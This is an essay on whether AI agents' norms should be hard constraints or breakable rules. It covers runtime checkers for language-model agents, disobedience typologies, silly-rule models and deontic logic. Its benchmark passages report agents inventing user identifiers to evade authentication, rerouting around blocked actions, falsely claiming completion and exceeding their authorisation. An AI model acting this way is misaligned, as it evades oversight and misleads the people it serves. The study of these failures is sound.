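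Obligations are usually harder to build in than prohibitions. Bench-Capon points out that if an agent has five actions available, a designer can forbid one by removing it but has to remove four to make the fifth obligatory. In the model of Ågotnes and colleagues, some move always follows, so an agent with one move left is certain to make it. In a real program, removing the other actions may not be enough, because the program may crash or do nothing.

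### Runtime checks on language-model agents

Developers now apply the same approach to language-model agents, using software that checks an agent's tool calls before they take effect. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for writing such checks as rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, whenever B is about to place an order, a rule might check whether the amount is above $2,000 and, if so, require confirmation from the laboratory.

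*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. Each step of the plan states the tool, its arguments, the permissions required, the estimated cost and whether the effect is irreversible. Nine fixed rules cover matters such as permissions, budget limits and access to sensitive data, and a statistical model adds a risk score between 0 and 1. The software also keeps a running total of costs across a session. A rule applied to each order separately would allow ten orders of $1,900, each below the laboratory's limit.

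When a check blocks a forbidden action, the agent has to revise its plan to complete the task. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found a persistent gap between safety and task success in agents working under such checks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports results from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with customers under a company's policies. Runtime checks stopped up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route when the software blocked the first.

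One of the two percentages is a share of actions and the other a share of tasks, so a check can stop most unsafe actions and still leave many tasks unsafe. Suppose a check stops 94% of unsafe actions and an agent attempts ten during a task. If each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.94<sup>10</sup>, or about 46%. The probability would be higher for an agent that learns from each refusal where the check is weak.

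Checks can also help agents finish their work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short pieces of code that examine a tool's arguments and the state of the database before a call goes through. These checks raised task success on a benchmark by preventing agents from silently corrupting records in ways that made the task impossible.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, provide more detailed measurements. Their software, SpecHarness, extracts obligations from an agent's instructions. It blocks some actions in advance and checks the results of others. It accepts a task as finished only when it has evidence that the agent has met every mandatory obligation the software can check. Li and colleagues tested seven models on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, in which agents use tools and written procedures to produce files and other results. The average pass rate rose from 61.1%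 to 73.1%. For one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, they also made a comparison with an adaptation of the AgentSpec method:

| Method | Tasks passed | Instructions not satisfied | Runs accepted as complete that failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime check | 71.3% | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| *AgentSpec* | 78.2% | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| SpecHarness | 85.1% | 6.3% | 6.9% |

Rules about actions improved agents' conduct but did much less to prevent false claims of completion, because an agent can take only permitted actions and still fail to produce the required result. SpecHarness also gave agents feedback and a chance to repair their work, so its gains did not come from blocking alone.

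Only 44% of the mandatory obligations that SpecHarness extracted from SkillsBench were suitable for checking before the agent acted. For the other 56%, the software had to examine the result. On GuideBench, a set of 1,042 tasks in which agents make decisions under written guidelines, none of the obligations were suitable for checking beforehand.

Li and colleagues' software relied on blocking an action only if every other way of producing the same effect either went through the check or was unavailable to the agent. The coding agents' planning mode that disabled one method of editing files but left another open would fail this requirement. So would a spending limit on B's card if B could also buy on account.

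### What lies inside the system and what lies outside

A designer can regiment only what the software controls. Noriega and colleagues distinguish what lies inside a system, which its software can manipulate directly, from what lies outside, which the system can only regulate. A bank can make sure that an account is never overdrawn by refusing any payment that would exceed the balance, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account contains.

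Similarly, the marketplace can block a payment between B and S or treat their order as void, but it cannot make S ship the sensors or pack working ones. Noriega and colleagues rule out regimentation for commerce between autonomous parties because nobody can force a seller to ship or a buyer to pay.

A marketplace can build the payment norm in as a constraint by bringing the money inside the system. It could take $1,500 from the laboratory when B places the order and hold it until S delivers, so B would be unable to withhold payment. A $150 deposit from S would secure the refund in the same way. However, each principal loses the use of its money while the marketplace holds it.

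Delivery still happens outside the marketplace, which now has to check whether it has taken place. A courier's scan can show that a parcel reached the laboratory by day 10, but not that it contained 100 working sensors. If the marketplace releases the money automatically based on the scan, S gets paid even if the sensors are faulty. The payment is then regimented, but it depends on a report that may be wrong or incomplete.

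When the goods are digital, more of the transaction takes place inside the system. A marketplace that holds both a file and the buyer's money can exchange them in one step, so neither party can take one without giving up the other. It may still have no way to check whether the file is any good. Artikis and colleagues regard the opportunities for effective regimentation as "usually very limited", so they also specify sanctions.

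### When a constraint is the better tool

Prevention is most valuable when nobody can undo the harm. No fine could compensate for a collision in the tunnel, and Bench-Capon distinguishes such cases from overdue library books, where a fine may leave both the library and the borrower content. Deterrence may still help, but it leaves the disastrous act possible. Prevention also matters when agents act quickly, because a faulty agent could place hundreds of orders before anybody reads the first alert.

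A constraint works well only if software can apply it correctly, however serious the harm it is meant to prevent. The conditions have to be clear enough for a program to check, and there should be no legitimate exceptions. A $10,000 ceiling on B's credential is a good candidate, because the amount of an order is a number and the laboratory has no reason to let B spend more. An instruction to buy only suitable equipment would work poorly as a constraint, because a program at the checkout cannot determine what is suitable.

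The laboratory's $2,000 limit is clear enough, but it has exceptions; the laboratory might approve a $3,000 order, for example. If it had lowered the credential's limit to $2,000, B could not place that order until somebody raised the limit again. A rule that requires confirmation above $2,000 allows such exceptions but adds some delay. It does not help in an emergency where breaking the limit would be justified but nobody is available to confirm.

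Constraints also tend to forbid harmless acts, since designers have to forbid whatever might lead to the harm. The eastbound train could often enter the tunnel safely while the westbound train was waiting, because the westbound driver might stay put. But the eastbound driver cannot know this in advance, so the norm requires the eastbound train to wait. Bench-Capon adds that a simple diagram may not show how long this wait can be. If the tracks are long, the westbound train may be out of sight for long periods, and the eastbound driver will not know whether it is away. The eastbound train could then be held up for much longer than the rule seemed to require.

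SpecHarness normally lets a check block an agent only if the check proved reliable during development. When Li and colleagues dropped this requirement, SpecHarness accepted slightly fewer failing runs as complete (5.7% of all runs, down from 6.9%), but the pass rate also fell, from 85.1% to 79.3%. The percentages imply that GPT-5.6 Sol failed six of the 62 tasks it had passed without SpecHarness, compared with two when only reliable checks could block. Agents' results vary from run to run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

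Even an accurate check can block many more legitimate acts than harmful ones if harmful acts are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 orders in a marketplace are fraudulent, and a check stops nine of them but also stops 1% of honest orders. It will block about 100 honest orders along with the nine fraudulent ones. That may be acceptable if an honest buyer can clear up the mistake in a minute, but not if a laboratory loses a week's work waiting for sensors. The marketplace may also find it hard to learn from these mistakes, because it can't see how a blocked order would have turned out.

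## What do norms do in society that constraints do not?

Constraints can block legitimate orders by mistake. In a November 2025 paper, Dignum and Dignum describe a more general problem with turning norms into constraints. They argue that norms do not work this way in human society and that constraints miss what makes norms powerful, though they accept that a set of constraints would be an easy way to give agents social rules.

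Dignum and Dignum argue that people ordinarily follow norms and so know what to expect of one another, which simplifies dealings that would otherwise be very complicated. A norm's importance becomes apparent when people decide to break it. For example, people do not object when the partner of a woman in labour breaks the speed limit on the way to hospital. Dignum and Dignum conclude that such behaviour, especially violations, points to values that members of a society share. In this case, people want drivers to respect the speed limit but think reaching the hospital matters more.

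A car that could not exceed the speed limit would support the same expectations, probably more reliably. But it could not go faster when the couple needed to reach the hospital, and people would have no chance to show what they think the limit is for. The case against constraints therefore depends mainly on violations and how other people respond to them. The response is essential because a speeding car looks the same whether the driver is taking someone to the hospital or is late for lunch.

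Dignum and Dignum's other example concerns orders at work. A boss can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, because helping the meeting run is part of the secretary's role, but cannot ask for coffee at home. This differs from the hospital case more than they suggest, because the partner there breaks a norm that applies to every driver, while a secretary who refuses to take coffee to the boss's house breaks no norm, since the boss has no institutional power to give that order. In both cases, though, somebody has to judge whether a rule or an order fits the situation, and a list of permitted actions that included "bring coffee" would not settle that.

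### Rules as reasons for criticism

The word "expectation" has two meanings here. A predictive expectation is a belief about what will happen, and people give it up when it proves wrong. People keep a normative expectation even when it is disappointed, because the other party ought to have met it. If S delivers late three times, the laboratory may predict that the next delivery will be late, but it will still insist that S owes it the sensors on time.

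The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a related contrast between habits and rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Most people in a town may shop on Saturdays, but nobody reproaches a neighbour who goes on Tuesday. When a group has a rule, its members treat breaking it as a fault and the rule as a good reason to criticise whoever broke it. Hart called this the internal point of view. Someone who only recorded traffic could learn to predict that cars will stop at a red light, as people predict rain from clouds, but would miss that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop and as grounds for complaint against anyone who does not.

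On Hart's account, a rule differs from a habit because breaking a rule is grounds for criticism. A constraint that never fails produces regular behavior but leaves nothing to criticize. If the credential check makes it impossible for B to place a $12,000 order, nobody can reproach B for placing one or praise it for holding back. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, similarly argues that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI system to be accountable under it. An agent that has to answer for a violation has not conformed, and a system may conform without being committed to the norm. Commitment includes being ready to accept criticism for a failure and to try to do better.

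A traffic-light experiment supports the idea that rules create expectations even without penalties. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, asked participants to move a circle across a screen while their starting money of 20 units fell by one unit a second. The rule in the instructions was to wait at the light until it turned green. Waiting cost participants about half their money. They were anonymous and alone, and jumping the light hurt nobody. Even so, 70% of them waited, as did 58% of those who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost.

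Separate groups of about 100 people judged the task from outside. Their median guess was that 60% of participants would wait, and about 90% thought that most people would consider jumping the light socially inappropriate. The rule had no evident purpose, so these expectations must have arisen largely because somebody had stated it. In *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015) likewise found that people may comply when nobody can sanction them, provided they regard what others expect of them as legitimate.

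### When technology makes lawbreaking impossible

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword asks what a society loses when it replaces rules with technology. In *Code, Control, and Choice* (2005) and *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he contrasts rules, which tell people what they ought to do, with designs that limit what they can do. For example, a station without ticket barriers relies partly on passengers' honesty, and installing barriers removes that need. A community may want its members to do the right thing because it is right. Brownsword worries that technology gives them fewer opportunities to do so when it leaves them no alternative, even if their behaviour improves.

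In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) write that designers may be tempted to replace norms with constraints when an activity moves online, because constraining people is easier there than in the physical world. They argue that making violations impossible can infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe. They also think disobedience may be a sign of bad rules. If people break a norm deliberately, their reasons may show how to improve it, and if they break it unknowingly, the institution may have failed to explain what the norm is or who it applies to.

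Constraints preserve some of this information. The laboratory would see from a log of refused payments that B had tried to place a $3,000 order, and B could attach a reason to the request. But people and agents may stop asking if they expect a refusal.

### An absolved researcher and four kinds of disobedience

Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* gives the most developed example of a useful violation. Singh designed a way for research institutions to govern the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a shared system of ocean instruments and data. In one scenario, collaborators agree not to publish joint results unilaterally. A researcher then discovers a severe algae bloom hidden beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay and reports it to the press. This breaks the agreement, but the sanctioning process absolves the researcher because the violation was necessary to protect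 public health and safety.

Software could not have enforced this ban completely, since the researcher could always use an outside website or call a journalist. Singh therefore assumes that any participant may violate a norm and that the others need somewhere to complain. Penalties can include a public retraction or the loss of an account. He aims for what he calls coherence, a looser standard than correctness that allows a system to return to a good state after a violation. In the algae case, the system can recover without punishing anyone or abolishing the ban.

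Slavkovik and colleagues extend this approach to violations that deserve other responses. They define disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm and distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | Example | How the agent presents it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | It would rather hide the violation and has no justification | Impose the sanction and consider whether monitoring needs to improve |
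| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | It offers a justification and expects no sanction | Record the violation, waive or reduce the sanction, and keep the norm |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post pictures of breasts that a platform bans, to promote cancer checks and breastfeeding | They act publicly, explain why the norm should change and accept the sanction | Impose the sanction and pass the protest to those who review the norm |
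| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines do not matter to the rich | The owner wants publicity and the sanction, and offers no reason | Impose the sanction, ignore the case when reviewing the norm, and review the sanction |

Unintentional violations are a separate category. An agent with a valid excuse receives a milder response, and the institution looks for ways to make its norms clearer.

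To sort a case, the institution first establishes that a norm applied and that the agent broke it. It then checks the agent's account against logs, sensor data or witnesses. If the agent claims an emergency but the evidence does not support the claim, the institution treats the case as a direct violation, which is the default category.

Slavkovik and colleagues also separate norms from the policy for enforcing them. A taxi speeding with a sick passenger has still broken the limit, and the violation stays on record even if the institution waives the fine. Suppose the laboratory's freezer fails overnight, and B orders a $3,000 replacement to save the samples and reports this at once. The laboratory can check the temperature log, excuse B and leave the $2,000 limit in place. If the log shows a third failure in a year, it might also reconsider the limit or buy a better freezer. If B had placed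 the same order to get a discount and not reported it, the marketplace's record would look identical, so the laboratory needs to know B's reasons as well as its actions.

Singh's researcher fits the category of justified exception. The case also resembles whistleblowing, which is disclosing an organisation's information to reveal a danger to the public. Slavkovik and colleagues deliberately leave whistleblowing out of their scheme. Whistleblowers are sometimes anonymous. An anonymous warning about the algae could have protected the public equally well, but the institution would have had nobody to ask for a justification.

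The scheme is supported by examples, but its authors have not yet implemented it. They assume a single set of norms and an institution that makes no mistakes, though they acknowledge that agents should be able to contest its decisions. However, B answers to both the laboratory and the marketplace, which could reasonably classify the same act differently.

### What silly rules reveal

Onlookers can also learn from a violation whether a group enforces its norms in general, not just the one that was broken. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, use this to explain "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. One of their examples comes from the Awá, a people of Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them. They use only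 dark feathers, although brightly coloured ones would presumably fly just as well. Ethnographers could tell that these were norms because others mocked the one man who used bright feathers and overlong arrows.

In their model, groups of 100 agents rely on their own members to enforce rules. In each interaction, one member is the victim and another is the bystander, while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members are punishers, who always act against violations when they are bystanders, and the others never do. The outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains one point if the outsider complies and loses one otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. An agent may leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

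Members do not know the share of punishers, but every interaction, including those under silly rules, gives them some evidence. Silly interactions are additional to important ones, so if they make up 90% of the total, a member observes ten bystanders for each important interaction. Punishers lose a little each time they signal that they will punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero, members lose almost nothing from their uncertainty about the share of punishers as the proportion of silly rules approaches 100%, because they can learn nearly everything they need from interactions in which they have nothing at stake.

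When signalling has a cost, the value of silly rules depends on how much members already know:

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Members' confidence in their estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | High | Groups shrink and collapse more often as the cost of signalling rises |
| False alarm | 60% | Low | If signalling is cheap, more members stay and more groups survive |
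| Real decline | 40% | Low | If signalling is cheap, groups collapse sooner, which saves their members from further losses |

With or without the false alarm, members start by estimating that 60% of the group are punishers. In the stable group, this estimate has the weight of 50 past observations, so three non-punishers in a row reduce it only to 57%. The false alarm lowers members' confidence, leaving the estimate with the weight of two observations, and the same three non-punishers reduce it to 24%. Bad luck may then drive members out of a group that is worth staying in. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly and 90% of rules were silly, about three-quarters of groups survived for 250 time steps after the false alarm, with an average of 50 members. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules had usually lost most of their members.

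These results suggest a drawback of constraints that the Dignums do not discuss. If nobody could break a dress code, members would learn nothing from it about anyone's willingness to enforce other rules. Similarly, a marketplace that made all its minor rules impossible to break would give buyers fewer chances to see whether it acts against sellers who ship late. But the model did not include constraints, and the results for the stable group show that the information can be worth less than what it takes to get it.

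In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that silly rules can also give agents practice in enforcement. Their simulated agents learned by trial and error to collect berries worth four points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent earned only one point per berry. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which colour was poisonous.

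Agents could also zap one another, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If a berry was taboo, the other agents saw any agent that ate it change colour, and zapping that agent earned a net 15 points. Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. They trained 15 populations under each condition, each with 12 agents, eight of which played at a time.

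The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries only when there was a taboo, and they learned faster with two taboos than with one. They first became good at punishing offenders and then learned to avoid the taboo berries. The second, silly taboo gave them more offenders and so more practice at punishing. Total rewards were higher with two taboos only in the fourth, fifth and sixth tenths of training, and the result for the sixth did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. In an earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the researchers also varied the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. The benefit tended to be larger when the problem was harder, but it did not increase steadily.

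The experimenters chose the taboos, marked every offender without error and rewarded accurate punishment. The simulation therefore shows what agents can learn from punishment when violations are obvious, but not how a group comes to agree on what counts as a violation. If the designers had prevented the agents from eating poisonous berries, the agents would not have needed taboos or punishments. The result therefore supports breakable norms only for harms that designers cannot remove.

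Later work suggests that some language-model agents draw inferences from punishment, within limits. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated agents placed more trust in those who had punished somebody else's misconduct. People do the same, but the effect was weaker in the agents and appeared only when the researchers had them reason explicitly about their partners. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found that agents trying to infer a group's norms from its behaviour and sanctions also copied its irrelevant habits.

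People seem to learn more from visible violations than from visible compliance. In a later round of the traffic-light experiment, 77% of participants waited when they were alone, and seeing other people's circles wait made little difference. In groups of two or more, one circle jumping the light reduced compliance by about eight percentage points, and when all six jumped, only 55% of participants waited. Participants could see that somebody had broken the rule but not why, just as drivers who see a car speeding to hospital don't know the reason. A group that excuses violations may therefore need to make its reasons public. Similarly, in the *Punish and Voice* experiments, punishment increased cooperation when people combined it with a message about the norm.

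### Writing the exceptions into the constraint

A designer could handle the hospital case by adding an exception. Many countries already exempt ambulances from speed limits, and a car's speed limiter could switch itself off in a medical emergency. But Slavkovik and colleagues argue that nobody can list every desirable and undesirable situation except in a small, controlled environment. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), contains a similar warning that clear rules "fail to anticipate every situation". Singh imagines the ocean researchers amending their ban so they can send data to a sponsor, but that exception would not have covered a warning to the press about algae.

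An exception that is easy to write may be hard for software to apply. If the car requires only the passenger's word that there is an emergency, anyone in a hurry can claim one, but requiring proof may delay a real patient. The designer could let the driver override the device and have someone review the reason later. This is a sensible compromise, but it turns the constraint back into a norm that the driver can break after an extra step.

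The reply is weaker where exceptions are few and easy to verify, as when the laboratory confirms an order above $2,000. It also weakens with experience, because each violation people accept can become a written exception. After the freezer failure, the laboratory could let B spend up to $4,000 on a replacement whenever the temperature sensor reports a fault. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems normally follow stored rules and fall back on more flexible reasoning when circumstances change. For example, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may serve no purpose after the emergency ends. The system must still recognise that the change matters, which requires some of the judgement designers hoped to avoid by using a rule.

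### Breaking norms for bad reasons

An agent that can break a norm to save a patient can also break it to save time. The agent in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) assigns values to its goals and norms and chooses the plan with the highest total, so it violates a norm whenever doing so increases that total. If B valued completing a purchase at 10 and respecting its spending limit at 8, it would exceed the limit whenever it saw no other way to complete a purchase.

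The decision method of Slavkovik and colleagues has the same weakness. In their example, an activist compares posting a banned image openly with posting it secretly. For each pair of options, the method adds up the reasons for choosing one and the reasons against choosing the other. An option is acceptable if the reasons for it are at least as strong as those against it. With the weights in the example, the reasons for posting openly total 6, including 4 for the chance of reform, and the reasons against total 4, including 2 for the greater risk of detection, so posting openly is acceptable. But for an activist with no interest in reform, the reasons for posting openly would total only 2, and the method would require posting secretly instead.

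In tests by Zhang and colleagues, language-model agents exceeded their authorisation in about a fifth of runs, although they could have completed every task without doing so.

Defenders of breakable norms can reply that others can examine the agent's reasons for breaking a norm, reject them and impose a sanction. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) adds that a person may responsibly make a machine violate a norm only if they understand that the violation will occur and accept liability for it. That liability gives the person a reason to prevent bad violations, even if penalties do not influence the machine.

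However, sanctions deter people only under certain conditions. In another version of the traffic-light task, jumping the light also cancelled a $1 donation to charity. A 10% risk of losing all their earnings barely changed how many participants waited, but a 90% risk raised compliance from 62% to 78%. If an institution rarely detects violations, its penalties will therefore probably deter few of them. The liability rule also covers only violations that a person knows about beforehand. When B orders a freezer in the middle of the night, the laboratory's staff may not know until morning.

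Designers could reduce the danger by giving agents more freedom to refuse than to act. In another of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a robot guide dog refuses to lead its user forward because a car is running a red light. A mistaken refusal would usually cause only a short delay. But refusing is not always safer. An agent that wrongly withheld a hospital's payment for medicine could do serious harm.

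### Whether software needs human norms

Human norms suit people, who learn slowly, feel shame and cannot be redesigned, but software might do better with something else. Slavkovik and colleagues themselves accept that constraints are adequate for computational tools without agency, and Brownsword's concern for moral choice does not obviously extend to a purchasing program. Trading agents that could read a marketplace's enforcement records would not need silly rules to find out whether it punishes late sellers. Imitating people also has drawbacks. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that a robot trained on older stories for children might absorb norms of parenting that people have since abandoned, and help preserve them.

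The best reply is that these agents act for people. A constraint on B also restricts the laboratory, which may have good reasons to break a norm and accept the consequences. For example, it might withhold payment because it believes the sensors are faulty, and leave S to complain. A marketplace that pays S automatically on proof of delivery removes this choice. Software agents may also affect norms among people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored silly rules would make it harder for human drivers to judge how well others enforce the important ones.

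This reply shows that the norms between principals should often be breakable, but not that every program should decide for itself when to break them. The laboratory could confine B to its instructions and let only staff authorise a violation. That would keep the choice with people who can answer for it, but if the freezer fails at night and nobody responds to B's request, the laboratory will lose its samples.

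## How can an expectation be written so that a machine can track it?

Before anyone can excuse or punish a violation, somebody has to notice it. If the sensors arrive late, the parties need to work out what S owed, to whom, and what it owes now. Agents may make thousands of such deals a day, too many for people to check by hand, so software has to be able to compare the terms with events.

### Predictive and normative expectations

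The difference between predictive and normative expectations affects what software should store. Suppose S makes three late deliveries to B on the same terms as the sensor purchase. A program that stored only a forecast would revise it to predict late delivery and have no record of B's three claims for $150.

The contrast comes from sociology. Luhmann (2014), in *A Sociological Theory of Law*, first published in German in 1972, calls predictive expectations "cognitive" and contrasts them with normative ones. *Legal Function from the Perspective of Luhmann's Social System Theory* describes the normative attitude as one of "not learning". On this account, people find it hard to keep an expectation that events repeatedly contradict, and the law helps with an organised system for deciding who was in the right. B can combine the two attitudes by pressing its claims against S and buying its next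 sensors elsewhere.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses "normative expectation" in a different sense. In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), she defines a social norm as a rule that enough people know about and prefer to follow if they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people must also believe that others may punish or reward them. These conditions help explain why people follow norms, but a record of debts does not depend on them, because S owes B the sensors whatever S believes about B's expectations.

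One reason to write norms down is that software may fail to infer them from behaviour. Bicchieri gives an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and claim a favour in return. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share what they caught. A complete log of their behaviour would contain very little sharing, and a program that learned from it would probably miss the norms that explained their behaviour.

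### What a stated norm lets B plan

B knows nothing about how S's software works, but it knows that S must deliver by day 10 and what S owes if it doesn't. Sometimes that is enough for B to decide whether to order. Suppose a late delivery would cost the laboratory $150 in lost work. If S always pays the $150 when it is late, the laboratory is as well off as if the delivery had been on time, so B can place the order without estimating how reliable S is.

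More generally, let p be the chance that S delivers late, L the laboratory's cost from lateness in dollars, and q the chance that S pays the $150 when it is late. The laboratory's expected loss from lateness is p(L − 150q). When L is 150 and q is 1, the loss is zero for every value of p. If lateness costs $600, the expected loss is $450 × p even when S always pays, so B has to estimate p. If lateness costs $150 but S pays only half the time, the expected loss is $75 × p.

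The norm therefore helps B only as far as S keeps it or makes up for breaking it. B still has to predict whether S's principal will pay, but that is easier than predicting how S's software will behave, because it depends on things B can find out, such as the marketplace's rules and how much S would lose if the marketplace expelled it.

### Chisholm's paradox

A natural way to store S's duties would be in standard deontic logic, which explains "ought" through ideal states. It already had trouble with the example of errors and warnings, and S's case shows exactly where the trouble arises. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, list the axioms that the logic adds to ordinary logic. Two of them matter here:

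- K: O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ). If it ought to be that φ brings ψ with it, and φ ought to be, then ψ ought to be.
- D: Oφ → not O(not φ). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Suppose the marketplace also has a rule about delay notices, which tell a buyer that goods will be late. Let d stand for "S delivers on time" and n for "S sends a delay notice". Four statements describe the situation:

1. S ought to deliver on time: Od.
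2. It ought to be that if S delivers on time, it sends no delay notice: O(d → not n).
3. If S does not deliver on time, it ought to send a delay notice: not d → On.
4. S does not deliver on time: not d.

Any trader would accept all four statements, but together with axioms K and D they lead to a contradiction. Statement 2 and axiom K give Od → O(not n). Adding statement 1 gives O(not n), so S ought not to send a notice. Statements 3 and 4 give On, so S ought to send one. Axiom D rules out having both On and O(not n). In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could prove any claim, including that B owes S a million dollars.

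The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the puzzle in 1963, using the example of a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. Statements 2 and 3 have different forms, since O stands outside the conditional in statement 2 and inside it in statement 3. An obvious response is to give them the same form, which removes the contradiction but makes one of the marketplace's rules redundant. If statement 2 becomes d → O(not n), it is true merely because S did not deliver on time, and so is d → On. If statement 3 becomes O(not d → n), it follows from statement 1 alone, because the logic makes every consequence of an obligation obligatory. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if S is late, it sends B a birthday card.

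### Conditional duties and rules

One solution is to make the condition part of the obligation. Hatschka and colleagues write O(A/B) for "A is obligatory if B". A common way to interpret this is to rank the possible outcomes, for example:

1. S delivers on time and sends no notice.
2. S delivers on time and sends a notice.
3. S delivers late and sends a notice.
4. S delivers late and sends no notice.

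O(A/B) is then true if A holds in the best outcomes where B holds. In the best outcome overall, S delivers on time. The best outcome with on-time delivery has no notice, and the best with late delivery has one. All the marketplace's rules are therefore true together, and each is informative.

However, someone tracking the deal on day 11 wants to know what S has to do now. To find out, they have to infer "S ought to send a notice" from "S ought to send a notice if it is late" and "S is late". If the logic also let them infer "S ought to send no notice" from "S ought to deliver on time" and "S ought to send no notice if it delivers on time", the contradiction would return. Logics of conditional obligation therefore have to restrict at least one of these inferences.

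In a rule-based system, each norm is a rule that produces a duty when the facts meet its condition. S has not delivered on time, so the rule against sending a notice does not apply, and the program derives only the duty to send one.

Hatschka and colleagues build such a system in answer set programming, in which a programmer states rules and a solver looks for sets of conclusions that satisfy them. They write norms as weak constraints, which the solver may break for a penalty. It minimises the penalties for breaking the most important norms first, then those for lesser ones. They also require an agent to carry out every action that a solution lists as obligatory. If S has already missed the deadline, the solution contains the duty to send a notice but no duty to deliver on time, and the missed deadline appears only as a penalty. This works for advising S on what to do next, but a record of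 the deal also has to show which norm S broke.

Their work does show why any record must distinguish contrary-to-duty obligations from exceptions. In a standard example, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation. It applies once the rule against fences has been broken, and an owner who follows it is still in violation of that first rule. The seaside rule is an exception, so an owner who relies on it has broken nothing. If software stored S's $150 payment as an exception to the delivery deadline, S would appear to be in good standing however often it delivered late.

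The terms of the sensor purchase make this mistake easy, because they require S to deliver by day 10 "or refund $150". The laboratory needs sensors, so the sensible reading is that S has a duty to deliver and a second duty to pay if it fails. Read literally, however, the terms impose a single duty that S can meet in either way, so a supplier that never ships anything but always pays the $150 complies fully. Standard deontic logic cannot help the reader choose between these readings, since it derives "S ought to deliver or refund" from "S ought to deliver" anyway. The same reasoning derives a duty to post a letter or burn it from a duty to post it, a result known as Ross's paradox.

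### Norms that name both parties

Deontic logic also leaves out who is involved. In the lecture slides *Norms and Organizations*, Singh (2025) points out that "it is obligatory that the sensors arrive" mentions no agent, while "S is obliged to deliver them" mentions only one. In a sale, one party owes a duty to another, and B needs the record to show this because B is the party that may complain or agree to wait.

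Singh's design for the Ocean Observatories Initiative therefore gives every norm five parts:

- the subject, whose conduct the norm concerns;
- the object, the party on the other side of the norm;
- the organisation within which the norm holds;
- the antecedent, a condition that brings the norm into force;
- the consequent, the result that the norm is about.

For B's duty to pay, the subject is B, the object is S and the organisation is the marketplace. The antecedent is that the sensors arrive, and the consequent is that B pays $1,500 within five days. Singh uses the same five parts for five types of norm, which differ in how the antecedent and consequent determine whether someone has broken the norm:

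| Type | Meaning | Example | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The subject will bring about the result if the condition holds | B will pay S if the sensors arrive | The condition holds but the result does not |
| Authorisation | The object permits the subject to bring about the result if the condition holds | The laboratory permits B to place an order if it is for $2,000 or less | The subject brings about the result although the condition does not hold |
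| Prohibition | The object forbids the subject to bring about the result if the condition holds | S forbids B to publish its prices if they are confidential | The condition and the result both hold |
| Sanction | The object will punish the subject by bringing about the result if the condition holds | The marketplace will lower S's rating if S delivers late | None |
| Power | The object enables the subject to bring about the result by declaring it, if the condition holds | The marketplace lets B create a binding order if it is for $5,000 or less | The subject tries to use the power and fails |

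Under the entry for sanctions, if S delivers late and the marketplace never lowers S's rating, nobody has broken a norm, because the marketplace did not owe the penalty to anyone. But B should be able to complain if S withholds the $150, so the parties should write that payment as a commitment.

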